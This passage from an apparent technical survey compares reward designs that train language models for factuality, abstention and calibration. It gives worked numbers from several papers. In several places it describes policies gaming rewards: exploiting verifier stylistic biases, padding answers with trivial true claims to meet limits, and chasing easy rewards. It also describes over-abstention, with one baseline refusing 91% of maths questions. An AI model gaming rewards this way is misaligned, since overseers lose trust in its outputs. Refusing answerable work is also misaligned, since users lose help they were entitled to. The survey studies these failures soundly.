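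p > λ / (1 + λ)

| λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. For a threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose a right answer earns a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, where a is the largest and c the smallest. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's probability of being right is above a threshold of (b − c) / (a − c). Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, two sets of rewards with the same threshold produce the same advantages.

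Even a low confidence threshold can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 4% to 12%, just above the threshold.

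In a training run for another model, the policy learned caution faster than it learned facts. Wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell sharply within 40 steps, and right answers rose substantially only after that.

This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts and left it out of all the test prompts. The model then did not refuse any of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

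### Moving the threshold

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, which corresponds to λ = 1. The paper also reports versions trained with other rewards for abstaining. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The thresholds come from the formula above.

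| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being right. The policy gave 9.7 fewer answers per 100 questions, including 6.1 fewer right ones, so about 63% of the dropped answers were right. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% matched the prediction less well, because only about 13% of the dropped answers were right, rather than 25 to 50%. The arithmetic is a useful but inexact guide to what training will do.

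Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which favours that reward because both set λ to 1. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one earned, the version with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score 3.1 points per 100 questions, against −1.6 for the version with a reward of 0.

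Suppose a GRPO group contains eight responses to a question, of which two are right, two abstain and four are wrong. With rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, the advantages are 1.51, 0.30 and −0.90, so training reinforces both right answers and abstentions. If abstaining also earned −1, abstentions and wrong answers would both have an advantage of −0.58, and training would discourage them equally. With a reward of 0, abstaining has a positive advantage in this group because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If four were right and two wrong, its advantage would be −0.30.

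Teaching a model to abstain by imitation can make it abstain far too often. One of the baselines was fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a school maths test. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

A designer can also set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention on the questions the model had always failed, but this lowered their main score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use search, bases the reward for refusing on the model's earlier success rate on each question. It then subtracts a penalty that changes during training to keep the policy from collapsing.

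### When "I don't know" earns full marks

For short answers, Binary RAR gives 1 for a right answer or for abstaining, and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore matches the expected reward of abstaining only at 100% confidence, and earns less at any lower confidence. Only the KL penalty in the objective keeps the model answering.

For example, suppose the reference model answers a question 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), and the policy can change only how often it answers. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(−(1 − p) / β). With β at 0.1, it answers 87% of the time if p is 0.9, but less than 1% of the time if p is 0.2. With β at 0.01, it almost always abstains even when p is 0.9. The penalty thus controls when the policy abstains, as λ does, but less transparently.

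Chen, Asai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on two sets of questions, PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple choice). The figures are for before and after training:

| | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained (after training only) | 55.2% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
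| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Accuracy when told to guess | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

The last row shows that the model could still produce the answers after training, but it gave fewer right answers when it was free to abstain. These figures imply that it lost about one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA and one for every five on GPQA, and most users would accept either tradeoff.

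Even so, the trained model answers PopQA questions too often for someone with λ = 1. It gets 18.0% right and 26.8% wrong, so it scores lower than a model that refuses every question. Since the reward never favours answering, this result shows how strongly the reference model's behaviour persists after training. The team also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which limited how far the policy could shift toward refusing.

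Relying on the KL penalty to keep a model from always abstaining is risky. If every response in a GRPO group abstains, all the advantages are zero, so the reward can't train the model to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that abstention can also disable the KL penalty's restraining effect.

### Rewarding stated confidence

With a fixed λ, the policy must decide whether to answer based on a single confidence threshold. Alternatively, it can always answer and state its confidence, so that the reader or the application can decide what to do with the answer. The reward must then be a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected reward for reporting confidence honestly.

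Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

R = correct − (q − correct)², where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right about the bridge.

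| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. An honest policy gets an average reward of p², so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.31. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0, so the policy could increase its reward by being wrong on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is never more than 1.

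The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded right answers and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

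On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. An average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large. On an unfamiliar subject, a model that states 75% confidence might be right little more than half the time, so developers should check its calibration on their own kind of question before their application relies on it.

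### Long answers, claim by claim

In a long answer, the policy has to make this decision for each claim. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. With λ = 1, a policy that makes one decision for the whole answer should therefore refuse, which discards nine true claims on average, whereas a policy that decides claim by claim should keep all ten.

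The same threshold applies to each claim. Here are the average rewards for four claims about Ines Marlow, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Chance of being right | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leith | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Designed the Arden Bridge | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 55% | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Won a gold medal | 30% | −0.40 | −1.80 |

The policy should leave out only the medal when λ is 1, and also the opening date when λ is 3. Simply adding up these rewards would encourage padding, because every safe claim adds to the total whether or not the user wants it.

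*Only Say What You Know* derives the same threshold and applies it to the steps of a model's reasoning. Its method, calibration-aware generation, lets the model consider uncertain material while it reasons but teaches it to leave that material out of the answer, using supervised training rather than a reward. The team fact-checked each reasoning step and labelled it reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The team trained the model to write the reasoning, the reliability labels and the more cautious answer on its own.

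The table shows average VeriScore results over five benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Whole-answer abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |

Abstaining from the whole answer does badly even on precision, presumably because a refusal scores zero. The best cut-off was to call a step reliable if at least 40 to 50% of its claims were correct. That range suits the F1 score, which rewards coverage, but would be much too lenient for a list of drug interactions.

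For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if every claim had support, and subtracted up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. An answer with little detail that is certain to be correct therefore gets at least 0.8. To average more than 0.8, a detailed answer has to be entirely correct more than 80% of the time, which for ten independent claims requires about 98% certainty on each. As expected, the answers got shorter.

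Whether that was an improvement depends on how reliable the model already was. On the biographies from FActScore, the Qwen model went from 16.6 claims per response, 28.7% of them correct, to 8.0 claims, 75.7% of them correct. That is about ten fewer false claims and one more true one. On LongFact, where 89.9% of its claims were already correct, it went from 22.6 claims to 14.7, with 97.3% correct. It lost about six true claims to avoid two false ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above roughly 3.

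The share of biographies with no errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this overstates the improvement because the team counted refusals as error-free, and its trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography questions. The team also tried rewarding answers for containing more claims, which made them longer but less accurate.

### Letting the user's purpose set λ

No single penalty λ suits every user. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of being right. A user who writes "just give me your best guess" has accepted the risk, so λ should be near zero and the policy should answer. A user asking for a child's dose of a medicine may need at least 90% certainty, which means a λ of at least 9. At λ = 9, answering with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of −3, so the policy should abstain. A reward based only on factuality can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in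 what the user will do with the answer.

Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers produces a policy suited to one confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who needs a different threshold generally has to retrain the model or choose a different model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. A single model could then behave well at every threshold. They consider it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

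Few users will state a percentage, so the intent extractor would have to estimate one from the conversation. During training, the designer could vary λ with that estimate, provided the policy's input contains the same clues. Otherwise, the policy cannot predict the penalty and can only learn a compromise between the different values of λ.

The extractor also shouldn't rely on tone alone. A parent who types "roughly how much paracetamol for a 4 year old?" seems to want a guess. If the extractor reads the question that way, it sets λ to zero and the policy is rewarded for inventing a dose. A minimum λ for medical questions would prevent this, whatever the wording. It would also make abstention more common, and a bare "I don't know" doesn't help the parent much. The policy could instead ask for the child's weight, or state what it is sure of and say that the packet or a pharmacist can confirm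 the dose.

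## Combining intent and factuality into one reward

A response can be factually accurate without doing what the user asked, or the reverse. Policy optimisation needs a single number for each response, so the designer has to decide how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

### Sums, gates and constraints

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which Meta used when it trained a chatbot on heart reactions:

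r = w₁ · r_intent + w₂ · r_fact

The weights determine how large a gain in intent offsets a given loss in factual precision. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights, a 0.1 gain in the intent score offsets a 0.1 drop in factual precision.

A gate rules out such trades, because a response that fails one condition gets zero whatever its other merits. The designer can gate on facts or on intent, with very different results. Suppose a user asks who Ines Marlow was, and the policy writes three answers. Answer A is a full biography with one false claim out of ten. Answer B is entirely correct but covers only half of what the user wanted. Answer C consists of true statements about bridges in general. With invented scores, the rewards are:

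| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Factual precision | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, with weights of 0.5 | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gate on facts: intent score if precision is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Gate on intent: precision if intent is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | **1.00** | 0 |
| 5% limit on false claims, m = 2 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5% limit on false claims, m = 6 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.30 |

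If any factual error sets the reward to zero, a biography with one wrong date gets the same reward as an answer that ignores the question. Adding equally weighted scores for factuality and intent avoids this, but it gives an accurate answer that ignores the question half the maximum reward.

The rows with a 5% limit use a constraint. The historical model for this is *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. The policy then maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit d:

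maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

If c is the share of false claims instead of harm, this becomes an objective for factuality. A Lagrange multiplier, written m here, turns the constraint into a penalty, so that each response earns

r(x, y) − m · (c(x, y) − d)

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that training adjusts m along with the policy. While the policy breaks the limit, m rises and the penalty for false claims grows. Once the policy is well within the limit, m falls. In the table, answer B scores higher than answer A once m exceeds 4. The designer only has to choose a tolerable error rate, which is easier to justify than a weight.

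The limit applies to the average cost, however. *Safe RLHF* constrains the expected cost because guaranteeing that every response was safe proved too hard. A policy can therefore meet a 5% limit by making no errors on nine questions in ten and getting half its claims wrong on the tenth. Later methods, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews, require the limit to hold with high confidence or constrain the whole distribution of costs. If the cost is the share of claims that are false, the policy can also meet the limit by adding trivial true claims.

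A reward can combine a weighted sum with a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using checklists that label each item essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the items, but it drops to zero if the response fails an essential item or only partly meets two of them. A medical answer, for example, would lose some of its reward for a missing detail but all of it for a wrong dose. Across three training sets, the method beat training on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, though the gate was only one of several changes.

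### Letting the prompt set the weights

A poem and a question about a drug dose call for different weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that chooses weights for each prompt. It adds a linear layer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model to predict 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. (Despite its name, this network blends the scores and does not impose a gate in the sense used above.)

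Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted sum would have rewarded long answers. The team therefore adjusted each score r_i before combining them:

r_i′ = r_i − k_i · r_verbosity

R = Σ g_i(x) · r_i′

The team chose each k_i so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The gating network produces the weights g_i(x) and was trained on pairs of responses using the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters.

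This design has two weaknesses for factuality. The reward model predicts the correctness score from the text alone, without checking any evidence. The gating network also learns its weights from preferences, so if raters overlooked false details, it will give correctness too little weight. A designer could keep the prompt-dependent weights but replace the correctness score with a verifier's verdict and set a minimum weight for that verdict on factual prompts.

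Adding a weak score to a reward can make the reward worse. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged an ordinary preference score with a score from a separate model that rated several attributes. During PPO training on unfamiliar prompts, this average resisted reward hacking better than existing methods. But when the team used it to pick the best of up to 405 responses, it did worse than the preference score alone, because the attribute model had learned from little data. Training one shared model to produce both scores fixed this, and that model's preference score then worked about as well alone as in the average. The team measured quality with a larger preference model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen answers were true.

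Routing adapts to the prompt more coarsely, using the factual signal only when the prompt calls for facts. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to sort instructions by whether they need facts. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. All prompts supplied ordinary preference pairs for DPO, and fact-based prompts also supplied factual pairs, made from the most and least factually precise of the model's own responses. The team dropped a factual pair if the two responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

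| Training | Win rate against standard training | Factual precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: ordinary pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Both, with factual pairs for every prompt | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Both, with factual pairs for fact-based prompts | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9% |

Routing lowered precision by about two points and raised win rate by about five. Full FLAME also changes the supervised stage, training on the pretrained model's own answers to fact-based prompts and on human answers to the rest. A pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model motivated this change. Preference training that favoured answers written with the help of a search engine lowered precision on biographies from 35.7% to 23.5%, although those answers were more accurate. Training on the model's own answers, ranked by precision, raised precision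 from 37.9% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to hallucinate. This favours factual rewards that compare the policy's own responses, as GRPO does.

A weighted sum did almost as well as separate factual pairs. The team multiplied the factual score, which ran from 0 to 1, by five to put it on roughly the same scale as the instruction-following score, which ran from 1 to 5. They then added the two scores and chose the factual pairs by the total. This gave a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1%.

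Many prompts don't fit either group. A funny retirement speech that mentions when the Arden Bridge opened needs invention in most sentences, but the opening date must be accurate. Lin and colleagues tried classifying sentences as well as prompts, so that only sentences that make factual claims would count. Precision fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, which they attribute to classifier errors.

### Precision, detail and relevance

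The most informative test of a weighted sum comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where Chen, Kulikov and colleagues removed and restored the terms of their reward. In its full form it is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number that the evidence supports, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail, and λ is its weight, unrelated to the earlier penalty for wrong answers. W is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the model that training started from, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 0 otherwise. The starting model is also the judge, and it writes its own answer before comparing the two. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

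The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | n/a | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
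| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision in the table and the answers the judge preferred least often. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question had inflated both the precision and the number of supported claims in these answers. The reply about Leon Wildes that turned into a discussion of immigration law is an extreme case. Compared with rewarding precision alone, rewarding precision and relevance lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

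Even small weights have a large effect on the reward. At λ = 0.1, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds 0.1 × log(41/21) = 0.067 to the reward, as much as a 6.7-point gain in precision. If a response has 20 supported claims and 7 unsupported ones, the policy could add 20 true claims and 13 false ones and still raise its reward slightly. With λ at zero, adding 20 true claims and 8 false ones would leave the reward unchanged.

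In the experiment, the extra detail reduced relevance more than precision. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1, with μ at 0.1, increased the average number of supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2, which added roughly 0.04 to the reward. Precision fell by 1.1 points, which subtracted about 0.01. The win rate fell by 8.7 points, but at μ = 0.1 this subtracted only about 0.01 more, assuming the training judge scored the answers as GPT-4o did. The longer answers therefore received a higher total reward, so the policy learned to write them.

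The result for λ = 0.01 is harder to explain. At that weight, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims raises the reward by only 0.002, about as much as a gain of a quarter of a percentage point in precision. That is a weak incentive for such a large change, and some of the difference between the two runs may be due to chance.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose precision plus relevance for their main model. Part of its 23-point gain in precision came from a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which raised precision to 55.9%. DPO after the same supervised stage reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the DPO pairs reflected precision but not relevance. The study had no human evaluation, and it used VeriScore for both the training signal and the test, though in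 different implementations.

### One verdict for the whole response

Binary RAR, which fails any response that contradicts the saved evidence, has no term for relevance or detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared it with two other rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured the hallucination rate for long answers as the share of claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support, and for short answers as the share of questions answered wrongly.

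| Reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality score from a language-model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards are only three points apart, but general helpfulness, measured by AlpacaEval, falls by 12.5 points under VeriScore and by less than one under Binary RAR. On biographies, Binary RAR reduced the number of claims per response from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The judge's quality score made hallucination worse on long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that score by only 0.1 out of 10.

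The VeriScore reward in this comparison was the percentage of correct claims, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. Precision alone also made answers less helpful in their experiments. So the comparison shows that Binary RAR beats an incomplete version of their method. Binary RAR still kept its AlpacaEval score, even though it has no relevance term either.

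Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried intermediate designs. They turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, rewarded the share of claims that no evidence contradicted, and had the verifier rate responses from 0 to 10. Each did worse on the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness, because the policy exploited the verifier's stylistic biases or added true but less relevant statements. They conclude that the reward must be binary and cover the whole response.

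In an independent comparison, *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each of the two rewards and found almost no difference in VeriScore F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
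| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The starting model mattered far more than the choice of reward. Both rewards added about 6.5 points to Llama and almost nothing to the smaller Qwen models. These results suggest that neither reward is clearly better at improving factuality. F1 doesn't measure whether an answer suits the user, however, so *Only Say What You Know* doesn't show whether Binary RAR would keep its advantage in helpfulness.

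### Rewarding coverage directly

The number of supported claims is a poor measure of usefulness because any supported claim raises it. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) replaces it with a checklist for each question. Two language models list the key points that a good answer should cover, a third merges the lists, and each point is either required or optional. The coverage score C gives up to 0.8 for required points. Optional points can earn the remaining 0.2 only if the response covers all the required ones.

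The factual signal, G, is 1 if every factual sentence in the response is supported and 0 otherwise. Support comes from a supplied document or, if there is none, from general knowledge. R is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained model, and F is the number of supported sentences.

The team trained two models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives Qwen's result first and Llama's second. "Fully supported" is the share of responses with G = 1. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from a text in its prompt, and graders score responses using checklists. The creative-writing figure is a win rate against a fixed model.

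| Reward | Fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% / 21% | 46% / 36% | 16.0 / 19.4 | 12.6% / 6.4% | 20.8% / 4.6% |
| G | 41% / 51% | 33% / 16% | 11.7 / 8.6 | 9.0% / 1.7% | 10.8% / 1.6% |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R | 31% / 50% | 42% / 22% | 19.9 / 8.9 | 13.1% / 2.5% | 20.6% / 2.4% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 26% / 50% | 48% / 46% | 23.0 / 17.3 | 13.5% / 7.5% | 18.0% / 2.8% |
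| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 27% / 38% | 50% / 46% | 24.9 / 17.8 | 13.6% / 9.5% | 29.2% / 5.8% |
| C | 10% / 15% | 55% / 53% | 36.0 / 34.5 | 15.9% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 5.6% |

Rewarding only support made answers better supported, but they contained less. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, and the team had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding only coverage made answers fuller but less well supported. Only the three-part reward improved both models over their untrained versions on all three of support, CL-bench and creative writing, though some of the gains are small.

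Wang, Yang and colleagues call this reward soft because an unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for coverage. Under these weights, however, no response with an unsupported sentence can outrank a fully supported one. A fully supported response that covers none of the key points and loses to the untrained model's answer earns 0.5. A second response covers every required point and half the optional ones, so C is 0.9, and the judge prefers it, but one sentence lacks support. It earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.46 and ranks below the first. Even with perfect coverage, it would only tie. The soft reward does still rank flawed responses against each other, whereas a gate on G would give them all zero.

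If the designer replaced G with the share of supported sentences, the second response, with 19 of its 20 sentences supported, would earn about 0.94. The policy could then make more errors in exchange for more coverage, which may or may not be what the user needs.

The paper also states that multiplying G by the coverage score performed as badly as rewarding support alone on tasks not used in training. Its tables have no results for that version, so the evidence against gates is indirect.

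On biographies written without any source text, Qwen's coverage fell from 39% to under 5% with every reward, even the one based on coverage alone, so the choice of reward can't explain the drop. Excluding those biographies, the three-part reward raised Qwen's share of fully supported answers from 25% to 36% and its coverage from 48% to 65%, a better result than the table's overall averages.

### Why two all-or-nothing rewards behaved differently

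Binary RAR and G alone both pay 1 for a clean response and 0 for any other, and both teams trained Qwen3-4B. Binary RAR left that model's AlpacaEval score roughly where it was (41.7 before and 43.0 after), while G alone halved its win rate in creative writing. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Binary RAR | G alone |
|---|---|---|
| What fails a response | A contradiction with the evidence | Any contradicted or unsupported sentence |
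| Training prompts | Real user requests that call for facts | Half with a supplied document, half open user requests |
| KL weight for Qwen3-4B | 0.003 | Not listed |
| Stopping rule | Stop if any general benchmark falls by more than 10% | None described |
| Tests of usefulness | AlpacaEval, instruction following, maths, code | Coverage, CL-bench, creative writing |

The most plausible explanation is the difference between contradicted and unsupported content. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of contradicting the evidence and a 10% chance of lacking support. Cutting a response from 16 sentences to 8 raises its chance of passing from 72% to 85% if only contradictions count against it, and from 19% to 43% if every sentence needs support. The stricter rule therefore favors shorter responses much more strongly.

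Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only that rule. It may be incomplete, because Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward for the share of uncontradicted claims also made answers less useful. But that reward was graded rather than binary, so this evidence is inconclusive.

The KL weight is the only item in the table that has been tested directly. When Chen, Asai and colleagues lowered it to 0.001 in an ablation, the policy began to write short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. A weak or absent KL penalty could have contributed to the shrinking answers in the other study.

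Binary RAR's small losses in general abilities are partly a product of the stopping rule, which ends training before the method can do much damage. The VeriScore run stopped at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen by 23% by then, well past the rule's limit.

The effects of the prompts and the tests are also unknown. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't use checklists to measure coverage, and a model can leave out key points without lowering its AlpacaEval score. To isolate the most important difference, researchers could train Qwen3-4B twice with the same prompts, KL weight and number of steps, and fail responses only for contradictions in one of the runs.

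### A signal's effective weight

The weights in a formula don't determine how much each signal influences training. GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses to one prompt, so a signal that gives every response the same score has no influence, whatever its weight. In general, the influence of a signal is roughly

w_k · σ_k

where w_k is its weight and σ_k the standard deviation of its scores within the group. Dividing the total by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, rescales all the signals together and leaves their relative influence unchanged.

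*Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives precision a weight of 1 and relevance a weight of 0.1. Each signal's influence is its weight times its standard deviation within a group of responses. Suppose precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 and half the responses beat the reference answer. The yes/no relevance score then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so both signals have an influence of 0.05, even though relevance has a tenth of the weight. If the policy improves until 95% of its responses win, the standard deviation of relevance drops to 0.22 and its influence to 0.02, with the weights unchanged.

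The same arithmetic applies to 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R. If each response has a 5% chance of being fully supported, all eight responses in a group will fail G about two-thirds of the time. G is then the same for every response in the group, so the policy learns only to increase coverage and the judge's score. Factuality can therefore have no effect on training for the questions where the policy makes the most mistakes, even though it has half the weight in the reward.

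Differences in scale cause a similar problem. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example where the largest-scale reward of three accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total, so the other two have little effect on which responses training reinforces.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, fix the scale by standardising each reward within the group before adding them:

A = Σ w_k · (r_k − mean_k) / σ_k

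GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch. It also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two responses and two yes/no rewards. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much in the first case. On competition maths problems, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 points for one model and 2.3 for another.

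Those experiments used rewards that a program could compute exactly. Claim-checking scores are much noisier, and standardising them can turn small verifier errors into large advantages. GRPO's own division by the standard deviation can do the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that, for a single reward, standardising helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a learned preference reward, removing this step improved the quality and variety of the responses.

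Yu and colleagues stretch small score differences within a group of responses, but limit the range. If every response falls below a threshold on an item, the stretched scores stay between 0 and 0.5, and if every response is above it, they stay between 0.5 and 1, so stretching can't make a group of failures look like a mixture of failures and successes. The method still magnifies noise, so it is better suited to items that a program can score than to a verifier's verdicts.

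Adjusting the weights doesn't always work either. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to obtain than another, the policy often optimizes for the easy one regardless of the weights. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. In their maths experiments, the policy was rewarded for staying within a length limit only if it also solved the problem.

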